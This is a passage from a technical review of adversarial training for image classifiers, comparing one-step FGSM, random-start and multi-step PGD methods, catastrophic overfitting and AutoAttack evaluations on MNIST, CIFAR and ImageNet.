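Huang and colleagues trained only on perturbed images, using the ℓ2 step along the loss gradient. They compared this with ordinary training, dropout and Goodfellow's mixed loss. They limited their attacks to an ℓ2 length of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which amount to root-mean-square changes of about 0.054 and 0.010 per pixel value. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, followed by the percentage accuracy under their nearest-boundary attack.

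| Training | MNIST, two hidden layers | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.7 / 7.4 | 99.1 / 50.1 | 85.0 / 41.0 | 88.7 / 73.8 |
| Dropout | 98.2 / 19.3 | 99.2 / 48.9 | 88.1 / 46.6 | 89.5 / 68.7 |
| Mixed loss | 99.1 / 83.6 | 99.4 / 90.4 | 85.6 / 73.4 | 88.6 / 75.4 |
| Perturbed images only | 99.0 / 86.2 | 99.3 / 96.3 | 86.4 / 75.0 | 89.0 / 75.9 |

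Both kinds of adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by a wide margin in the first three columns. Network size may account for part of the difference in the first column, because the ordinary network had 100 units in each hidden layer, the dropout network 200, and the two adversarially trained networks 500.

Training on perturbed images alone did better than the mixed loss in every column, by 0.5 to 5.9 points. This does not show that clean images harm training, because the two methods also use different norms. Goodfellow's method uses the sign step, whereas Huang and colleagues trained with the ℓ2 step and tested within an ℓ2 limit. Their method did better even against sign steps of the same ℓ2 length, but by only half a point on the two-layer network.

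The last column is harder to interpret. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread over each batch of images. It raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 41.0% to 73.8%, almost as much as adversarial training did without batch normalisation. With batch normalisation, adversarial training added only 2.1 points. A test with one-step attacks cannot show whether the ordinary network became more robust or its gradient became a poorer guide for the attack.

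Huang and colleagues also tried perturbing the output of a hidden layer instead of the pixels during training. The two-layer MNIST network trained this way had 64.6% accuracy under the nearest-boundary attack, compared with 86.2% when trained on pixel perturbations. They observed that a small change to the pixels grew into a much larger change at the hidden layer, beyond what the network had trained on. Goodfellow and colleagues had found a related problem with hidden units whose output has no upper limit. The network can make that output so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer matters.

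### Comparing training with the three norms

Shaham and colleagues first used ordinary training on MNIST to produce a baseline network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 99.09%. They then attacked it with the one-step perturbations for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls and collected 1,203 altered test images that the baseline misclassified after classifying the originals correctly.

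In some of these examples, the ℓ1 step changed a single pixel. Goodfellow's linear explanation relies on many tiny changes adding up, but here one large change at the pixel with the steepest gradient was enough to cause an error. Shaham and colleagues show several such digits, which is enough to establish that single-pixel errors exist. They don't report how often the attack succeeded or how much the pixels changed, so we can't tell how common these errors are.

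They then retrained the network with Algorithm 1, once for each norm, and tested the three resulting networks on the same 1,203 images. For CIFAR-10, they repeated the experiment with a variant of VGG, a deeper convolutional network, and 1,712 adversarial examples.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 1,203 examples | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 1,712 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
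| ℓ1 | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| ℓ2 | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

ℓ∞ training came first and ℓ1 training last on both sets of adversarial examples. The gap between them was 46 points on MNIST but only 9 on CIFAR-10. ℓ2 training was close to ℓ∞ training on MNIST, where the difference of 3.4 points corresponds to about 41 images.

Clean accuracy rose in all six cases. Shaham and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, since a network that must give the same label throughout a neighbourhood of each training image should also do better on test images nearby. But the increases were only 7 to 24 images out of 10,000 on MNIST and 25 to 57 on CIFAR-10. The standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 10 images for MNIST and 29 for CIFAR-10, and Shaham and colleagues report one figure per network. Goodfellow's five runs are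 better evidence that adversarial training can help on clean MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, however, Huang and colleagues found that networks trained on perturbed images were 1.7 points less accurate on clean images than the dropout network, or 0.5 points with batch normalisation.

Shaham and colleagues also made new FGSM examples for each network from its own gradient, using a range of radii. All three adversarially trained networks were more accurate than the baseline on these examples, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

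### How much the fixed examples show

The baseline scores 0% on the fixed examples because Shaham and colleagues kept only images that fooled it. For the retrained networks, the same images are a transferred attack. Any other network would probably classify some of them correctly, even without adversarial training, because perturbations can lose much of their strength in transfer, as they did in Szegedy and colleagues' split-MNIST experiment.

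A second ordinary network, trained from a different random start, would have shown how much of the improvement came from adversarial training. Without that comparison, the 33.83% for ℓ1 training on MNIST is not clear evidence of any added robustness. The fresh FGSM attacks are more informative because they target each network directly.

The fixed set also combines examples from all three norms, and Shaham and colleagues do not report how many came from each norm or the accuracy on each. If 80% of the MNIST examples came from the ℓ∞ attack, a network could score 80% by classifying all of those correctly and none of the others. The 79.96% accuracy after ℓ∞ training therefore does not show whether that training protects against ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbations.

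Shaham and colleagues also don't state the radii they used for training or for the fixed examples. There's no standard way to match radii across norms, and different radii could change how the three methods rank. They released the scripts for their experiments. The paper appeared in *Neurocomputing* in 2018, with "neural nets" in the title changed to "supervised models".

### Possible reasons for the weak ℓ1 result

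The ℓ1 step changes one pixel, or at most a few, so almost all of each training image stays unchanged. On digits, the pixel with the largest gradient may already be at the limit of its range. A one-pixel step that must stay within that range then changes nothing, and the network trains on the original image.

The approximate penalty supports the same conclusion. To first order, ℓ1 training penalises only the largest entry of the gradient, and a network can lower that entry while many others stay moderately large. If all 784 entries have size 0.01, their sizes add up to 7.84. An ℓ1 attacker with radius 1 then raises the linearised loss by only 0.01, while an ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.1 raises it by 0.784. ℓ∞ training penalises the sum of the sizes, which also limits the largest entry because no entry can exceed the sum.

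The tests may also have favoured ℓ∞ training. All the fresh attacks were FGSM, the attack the ℓ∞ network trained on. If most of the fixed examples came from the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps, ℓ1 training was at a disadvantage there too. The ℓ1 radius may also have been too small for training to have much effect.

The experiments do not separate these explanations. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the number of changed pixels is not the whole reason. ℓ1 training came much closer to ℓ∞ training there than on MNIST, even though a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing one affects a smaller share of the image. The networks and images also differed between the two experiments, and the mix of examples and the radii may have differed too. Finding the cause would require separate accuracies for each norm, with stated radii. The results are therefore weak evidence about ℓ1 training in general, and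 later researchers built stronger ℓ1 attacks to train on.

### The missing test with stronger attacks

All three groups tested their trained networks only with attacks that linearise the network once. Szegedy and colleagues had already published a slower search in 2013 that takes many steps guided by the loss, but none of the three groups reported using it on their trained networks. Their reported robust accuracies are therefore upper bounds, and the true values inside the same norm balls could be much lower.

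Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM examples made with the adversarially trained network's own gradient reduced its accuracy to 82.1%, while examples made against the original network reduced it to 80.4%. An attacker with access to the network should do at least as well as one who uses a substitute. The difference is only 1.7 points, but it suggests that the trained network's gradient had become less useful for finding harmful perturbations, a problem known as gradient masking. Examples made against the trained network left the original one with an accuracy of 59.1%, compared with 10.6% for examples made with the original's own gradient.

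*Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 survey of attacks and defences by Serban, Poll and Visser, lists "FGSM training" and "strong adversary training" among the defences that attackers had defeated, and marks both as lacking a threat model. It gives the same verdict on most defences without a formal guarantee, so the list does not show how badly either failed. *Make Some Noise* (2022), a paper on one-step training, reports that at a radius of 6/255, networks trained with plain FGSM had a clean accuracy of about 65% and a robust accuracy of 0%, although their robust accuracy at the next smaller radius was about 40%.

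## Why one-step training can fail inside its own norm ball

The attacks that defeated plain FGSM training in *Make Some Noise* stayed inside the ℓ∞ ball that the training was meant to cover. A single linear step missed the harmful perturbations in that ball because the loss is not linear between the image and the ball's edge. Training can also increase this curvature, since the training loss is low when the one-step attack works badly, even if stronger attacks would succeed.

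### What a linear attack ignores

Taylor's formula adds a second-order term to the linear approximation of the loss:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels and describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. If the loss curves by at most λ in any direction, the new term is at most ½λ‖δ‖₂² in size. This limit need not be small. FGSM with a radius of 8/255 changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.031, but ‖δ‖₂² is about 3.

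The one-step attack chooses δ from the gradient g alone. Suppose an image has two pixels, g is (0.1, 0.1), and the second-order term of the loss is 5(δ₁ − δ₂)². FGSM with radius 0.1 brightens both pixels by 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.02. Brightening one pixel and darkening the other by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.2, even though the linear term is then zero. One-step training never uses examples from that corner of the ball, so it doesn't directly lower the loss there.

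Curvature along the attack's own direction causes a different problem. With s = sign(g), the loss on an FGSM example is, to second order,

J(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² sᵀHs

Training can lower this sum by shrinking the gradient, as intended. It can also make the last term negative, so that the loss peaks partway through the attacker's step and then falls.

A one-dimensional example shows how wrong the linear forecast can be. Let J(δ) = 2 + 2 sin(πδ/4), where the attacker may choose any δ from −8 to 8. At δ = 0, the loss is 2 and the slope is π/2. The linear forecast for the full step to δ = 8 is therefore about 2 + 12.6 = 14.6, but the true loss there is 2, so the attacker gains nothing. A step of size 2 reaches a loss of 4, the maximum over the interval, while a step of size 6 reaches a loss of 0, below the starting loss. An iterative attack with steps of 0.5 climbs to δ = 2 and stops because the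 slope there is zero. A developer who trains with the full step therefore sees a loss of 2 when the worst case is 4.

The second derivative at δ = 0 is also zero in this example, so the problem doesn't show up in the second-order formula either. Detecting it requires measuring the gradient at other points in the ball.

In networks built from rectified linear units, the class scores are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The gradient still jumps when a unit switches on or off, because a unit contributes to it only while on. Suppose part of the loss is 5·max(0, z − 0.02), where z is the change to one pixel. At the original image this unit is off and adds nothing to the gradient, but raising the pixel by 0.1 switches it on and adds 0.4 to the loss.

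### The degenerate minimum

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested adversarial training against an iterative attack, which Shaham and colleagues and the other early groups had not done. They trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet and replaced half of each batch with one-step adversarial examples. Their one-step attack took a sign step towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. The iterative version repeated this in steps of one brightness level. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

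| Training | One step, radius 16/255 | Iterative, radius 2/255 | Iterative, radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.5% | 23.3% | 0.7% |
| One-step adversarial | 73.9% | 29.1% | 1.5% |

Training raised accuracy under the one-step attack by 44 points, but raised accuracy under the iterative attack of the same radius by less than one point. Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that a network trained at one fixed radius resisted only perturbations of that radius, and so was not robust to the smaller perturbations inside the ball. They therefore drew a new radius for each image.

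*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained how such a result can arise. When the developer replaces the inner maximum with the loss at the one-step perturbation, a sufficiently flexible network can bring the training loss close to zero in two ways. It can classify every image in the ball correctly, or it can have a loss surface on which the one-step attack finds only harmless perturbations while the true maximum stays high. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum, which is possible because the parameters θ determine both how the network classifies the perturbed image and which perturbation the attack produces.

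A test of this explanation compared Kurakin's adversarially trained network with an ordinary Inception v3, using a radius of 16/256. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss found by an iterative attack on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the trained one. The average cosine between the one-step and iterative perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the trained one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average gradient norm was larger in the trained network, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, so the loss had not simply become flat around the images.

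This is the gradient masking that Goodfellow's MNIST results had shown signs of. Two further results show that the adversarially trained network appeared robust partly because its own gradient produced weaker attacks. Its error rate was 26.6% on one-step examples made with its own gradient and 36.3% on examples transferred from an ordinary Inception v4. Perturbations made with its gradient were also less harmful to ordinary networks, giving the ordinary Inception v3 an error rate of 36.4%, compared with 43.8% for perturbations from Inception v4. If the network had only learned to recognise strong one-step perturbations, its gradient would still have produced strong ones.

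### Label leaking

One-step examples can also become easier to classify than clean images. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained and tested on FGSM examples were much more accurate on those examples than on the originals. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation carries information about the label in a pattern simple enough for a network to recognise.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" counts a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it. A re-examination of Goodfellow's adversarially trained MNIST network in the same paper found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Nobody had noticed them because ordinary adversarial errors were far more numerous.

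The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, or when it took several steps, presumably because iterative perturbations are harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommend computing the gradient with the network's own most likely label. This removes the leak but does not make a one-step attack strong. Their ImageNet network, trained on perturbations that did not use the true label, still failed against the iterative attack.

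### Random steps and perturbations from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues proposed a stronger one-step attack that first makes a small random move and only then computes the gradient. For a total radius ε and a random part α, it is

x′ = x + α·sign(z), followed by x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇J(x′))

where z is Gaussian noise and ∇J(x′) is the input gradient at the new point. With α = ε/2, this attack raised the error of Kurakin's network from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random move raised it to only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first move than the gradient.

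Training on the stronger attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way correctly classified more than 90% of that attack's examples, but only 18.0% of those from 20-step PGD.

Their main remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the perturbations from other networks that are already trained and kept fixed, so changing θ cannot weaken those perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues measured the worst error over 20 transferred attacks, all made on networks not used in training. For Inception v3, this error fell from 40.8% with ordinary one-step training to 33.4% with perturbations from three fixed networks. For the larger Inception ResNet v2, it fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. The gradient also became more informative, as the one-step attack now reached up to 18% of the iterative attack's loss on Inception v3.

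A white-box attacker could still defeat the networks with ensemble training. Their error rates under iterative attacks and the random-step attack were similar to those of the network with ordinary one-step training. Ensemble training therefore protects mainly against attackers who must rely on transfer.

### Catastrophic overfitting

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) found that FGSM training can fail suddenly. A network first gains robustness to iterative attacks, then loses nearly all of it within a single pass through the training data. The paper named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

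In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%, so the one-step attack had approximated PGD well for most of the run. A developer who measured accuracy only under FGSM, the training attack, would have mistaken the collapse for a large improvement.

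The collapse depends on the radius. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255 in their experiments, a slightly larger radius than *Make Some Noise* reports. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed, though at larger radii. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) exam ines the same kind of collapse batch by batch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation also fell, from 0.82 to 0.00. Finer measurements showed this cosine declining for 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped, which is too short a warning for anyone who tests once per epoch.

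Pan also kept a running average of the network's weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. On the straight path from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but accuracy under PGD fell by about 70% or more. The training loss is nearly the same for the robust and collapsed weights, as the degenerate-minimum argument predicts, so it does almost nothing to steer gradient descent back to the robust ones.

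### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues proposed a simple repair. For each image, the developer draws a random change between −ε and ε for every pixel, computes the gradient at that point, takes one sign step of size α, and clips every change back to the range from −ε to ε. Their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 8/255, measured against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts, show how much the start and the step size matter.

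| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Original image, training stopped before the collapse | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD training | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

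One-step training with a random start took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD training. Wong and colleagues described it as just as effective as PGD training. That is true when it is compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy in Mądry and colleagues' original paper, but Wong and colleagues' own PGD-trained network scored 4.6 points higher than their one-step network.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the suggestion that the random start helps by making the training perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM produces only corners of the ball. They ran PGD training with every perturbation moved to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so perturbations from the interior of the ball were not necessary.

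Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. For n pixel values, the expected squared ℓ2 length after the step and the clipping is

n·(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this equals the squared length of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. They therefore trained with plain FGSM steps of 7/255, without a random start. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The formula also explains the failure at α = 16/255. A step of 2ε pushes every pixel to the edge of its range whatever the starting point, so the expected length equals that of a plain FGSM step of the full 8/255, and the protection disappears.

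A shorter step only postpones the collapse. Random-start training worked at radii up to 9/255 but had 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Stopping training before the collapse gave 22.24% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that random-start training, if run for many epochs, also collapses at radii where it otherwise works.

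### Keeping the gradient aligned

FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. This gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

They traced the fall to one filter in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. After the collapse, this filter resembled a Laplace filter, which detects edges and strongly amplifies fine noise. Its output on unaltered images was mostly negative, so most of its ReLU units were off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on and changed most of the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify filters with the same role in deep networks.

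Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos(∇J(x), ∇J(x + η))

where η is a fresh random point in the ball. The penalty ignores the length of the gradient and acts only on changes in its direction. With it, FGSM training did not collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, four times the usual radius. Training takes about three times as long as plain FGSM, because the developer has to differentiate through the gradient itself.

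### Other repairs

*Make Some Noise* extends the random start with N-FGSM, which draws noise from a range wider than the ball and omits the clipping. For example, with noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, the typical change per pixel is about 1.5ε. N-FGSM still delays the collapse, so shorter perturbations can't be the only reason noise helps.

Another group of methods reacts to early signs of collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, shortly before the collapse, a few one-step examples have a lower loss than the images they came from. This can happen when a step overshoots a peak, as the step of size 6 does in the sine example. The proposed remedy penalises changes in these abnormal examples during training. Other methods adjust the step size instead. According to *SORA* (2026), one of them sets it for each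 image by comparing the random noise with the gradient's direction.

Another option is to change the norm of the step. For a general ℓp ball, the perturbation that most increases the linearized loss is proportional to sign(g)·|g|^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. A large p gives nearly the FGSM step, and a smaller p changes pixels with small gradients less. For the four-pixel gradient (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and radius 0.1, p = 4 gives about (0.087, −0.073, 0.051, 0.051). This perturbation lies inside the ℓ∞ ball and is a third shorter than the FGSM step in ℓ2 norm. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes a method that adapts p during training. The method prevented collapse at 8/255 in every configuration tested, without added noise, and took 2% longer than FGSM training.

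### The collapse under ℓ1 perturbations

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks overfit to the few-pixel perturbations used in ℓ1 training and stay vulnerable to perturbations that spread the same budget over more pixels. They report that catastrophic overfitting is more likely under ℓ1 than under ℓ2 or ℓ∞, which they attribute to the usual method of changing only the pixels with the largest gradients. This may also have contributed to the weak ℓ1 result of Shaham and colleagues.

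Their method, Fast-EG-ℓ1, takes a single step along the full gradient, as if the ball were an ℓ2 ball, and then projects the result onto an ℓ1 ball:

δ ← projection of δ + √ε·g/‖g‖₂ onto the ℓ1 ball of radius 2ε

The projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets to zero any change smaller than that amount. The training ball has twice the radius of the ball in which the network must later resist attacks, so the projection subtracts less and can leave more pixels changed. With the four-pixel gradient and ε = 0.4, the step from the original image is (0.527, −0.316, 0.105, 0.105). Projecting it onto a ball of radius 0.4 gives (0.305, −0.095, 0, 0), which changes only two pixels. A radius of 0.8 keeps all four changes, at about (0.464, −0.253, 0.042, 0.042).

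Jiang and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 radius of 12. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 36.29% | 0.76 |
| One step with GradAlign | 36.38% | 1.52 |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 0.65 |
| Fast-EG-ℓ1 | 50.27% | 0.67 |
| Multi-step | 55.77% | 2.58 |

GradAlign, which prevents the collapse in the ℓ∞ ball, made almost no difference here. Fast-EG-ℓ1 closed more than two thirds of the gap between random-start and multi-step training, leaving 5.5 points. Much of this gain depended on training with a larger ball than the one used for testing. When both radii were 12, robust accuracy was only 38.15%.

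The failure is even harder to repair under an ℓ0 bound, where the attacker may change a limited number of pixels by any amount. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) report in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* that existing fixes for other norms don't properly prevent the collapse in this setting. They attribute the collapse to the one-step attack's poor choice of which pixels to change.

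### How far the repairs hold in 2026

Repaired one-step training can now make models about as robust to strong iterative attacks as multi-step training does, at least at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The best evidence comes from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compared over twenty methods using the same networks and training schedules and no additional images. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs, on CIFAR-10 and two harder sets of small photographs, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes).

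| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
| Random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |

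NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, and LIET removes label information during training. LIET scored within half a point of PGD on all three collections and took less than half the time. Plain FGSM scored above zero only because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that was most accurate under PGD on held-out images, usually one from before any collapse.

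LIET achieved its result with lower clean accuracy than PGD training. It correctly classified 50.5% of unaltered images on CIFAR-100, compared with 57.6% for PGD training, and 44.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 48.1%. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, but they have released the code and results for others to check.

The reliability of one-step methods varies more than their average accuracies show. NuAT nearly matched PGD training on CIFAR-10 but did far worse on the two harder datasets. ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, so at least one of its three runs largely failed. Under ten-step PGD, it averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so this short iterative attack missed most of the failure.

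Pan's later method improves robustness slightly. It penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, and it resets the network to its averaged weights whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset rule and none did with it. Networks trained with the rule averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The method also outperformed multi-step training by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

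Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. In one failed run, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the rule would not have detected the failure. The reset also works only if the averaged weights are still robust. It could not rescue plain FGSM training, because there the averaged weights also drift towards collapse.

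## Multi-step training and the difficulty of the ℓ1 ball

Multi-step adversarial training searches for each perturbation with projected gradient descent (PGD), which recomputes the gradient at each step. In the ℓ∞ ball, strong attacks of different designs now give nearly the same robust accuracy, so a weak search is no longer the main problem. The same method works poorly in the ℓ1 ball, where researchers overestimated the robustness of their networks until better attacks appeared.

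### Projected gradient descent in the ℓ∞ ball

PGD repeats a small version of the FGSM step. For one image and a radius ε, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ, with each pixel's change between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point x + δ, and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the permitted set. In the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each pixel's total change to the range from −ε to ε, and each pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.
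4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

The two-pixel loss from the previous section shows the benefit of the extra steps. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes this loss by 0.1δ₁ + 0.1δ₂ + 5(δ₁ − δ₂)², and FGSM with radius 0.1 raises it by only 0.02. Suppose PGD with the same radius starts at (0.03, −0.02) and takes steps of 0.025. The gradient there is (0.6, −0.4), so the first pixel brightens and the second darkens. After four steps the perturbation reaches (0.1, −0.1), where the loss is 0.2 higher than at the original image.

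The random start matters in this example because PGD from the original image, where the gradient is (0.1, 0.1), reaches the same corner as FGSM. About 10% of random starts also end there, those where the two changes differ by less than 0.01. Running the attack from two random starts and keeping the better result reduces the chance of missing the worst corner to about 1%.

### The 2017 experiments

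Shaham and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, had linearised the inner maximisation because they considered the exact problem too hard. Mądry and colleagues examined how hard it is in practice. For individual images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ℓ∞ ball. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and its final values were close together, with no outliers. The end points were almost as far apart as random points in the ball would be, and the loss dipped on the straight line between them. The ball therefore contains many separate peaks of similar height, and an attacker who reaches any of them does almost as well as one who reaches the highest peak found.

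They conjectured from this that no gradient-based attack will find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient-based attacks. They acknowledged that the experiments cannot rule out isolated maxima with higher loss, which even 100,000 random starts could miss.

They trained on MNIST with 40 steps of 0.01 at a radius of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of 2/255 at a radius of 8/255. Each image got only one random start per update, since it would get a new one the next time it came up. With seven steps, an update takes eight forward and backward passes, compared with two for FGSM training. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting networks.

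| Attack | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

An ordinary MNIST network of the same design was 6.4% accurate under FGSM. The strongest attack on MNIST took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, and the one on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps. Both networks did about four points worse under these attacks than under the weaker search used in training.

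Mądry and colleagues also trained networks of increasing size on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples. At these radii, the FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD and did poorly on clean images, which the researchers attributed to label leaking. At smaller radii, where the loss is closer to linear, FGSM produced nearly the same examples as PGD and was a reasonable attack to train on. This work came before researchers described catastrophic overfitting and found ways to delay it.

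FGSM alone can produce impossible scores. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.7, where an attacker can turn every image into the same grey.

A stronger search for adversarial examples helps only if the network is large enough. Some small networks that could learn to classify clean images learned to give every image the same label under PGD training. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss in training. Separating whole balls around the images takes a more complicated decision boundary than separating the images themselves, so robustness requires more capacity than clean accuracy does.

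### AutoAttack and the state of ℓ∞ robustness

If an evaluator chooses PGD's settings badly, a network can look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, the standard test since 2020, has fixed settings and runs four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of automatic PGD (APGD) that maximise different losses. APGD halves its step size and returns to the best point found so far when progress stalls. The third attack searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, the Square attack, changes square patches at random and uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack at one fixed radius for each of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

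Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack on 30 published models, with 1,000 test images for each. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the two best models had a robust accuracy of 67.8%. On ImageNet with the smaller radius of 4/255, robust accuracy ranged from 27.7% to 53.9% across ten models, and the best three were within one point of each other. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points, so the three are effectively tied. The models were a fixed selection, and newer ones may score higher.

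The best CIFAR-10 result is 22 points above the 45.8% of 2017, even though it was measured with AutoAttack, a harder test than the 20-step PGD used then. Multi-step search explains only part of this gain. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, which used no additional images, PGD training reached only 50.5%. The best models still fail on nearly a third of test images when each pixel value can change by 3% of its range.

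A better attack could lower these figures. Scionis and colleagues built a rival set of attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every radius. They chose the mix of attacks using 17 models and tested it on 13 others. At AutoAttack's standard radii, the robust accuracy they measured averaged 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack's for ℓ1 and 1.5 points lower for ℓ2, but 0.2 points higher for ℓ∞, where their attacks were slightly weaker. Tripling the computation improved their attacks least for ℓ∞ and most for ℓ1. They suggest that ℓ∞ attacks have little room left to improve because researchers have studied that norm most.

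The close agreement for ℓ∞ is good evidence that these models have few easily found failures left inside the ball. It is weaker evidence for models with masked gradients, because the competing attacks are all gradient-based. The ranking of models also depends on the radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ radius on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places in the ranking.

### Why the recipe works badly for ℓ1

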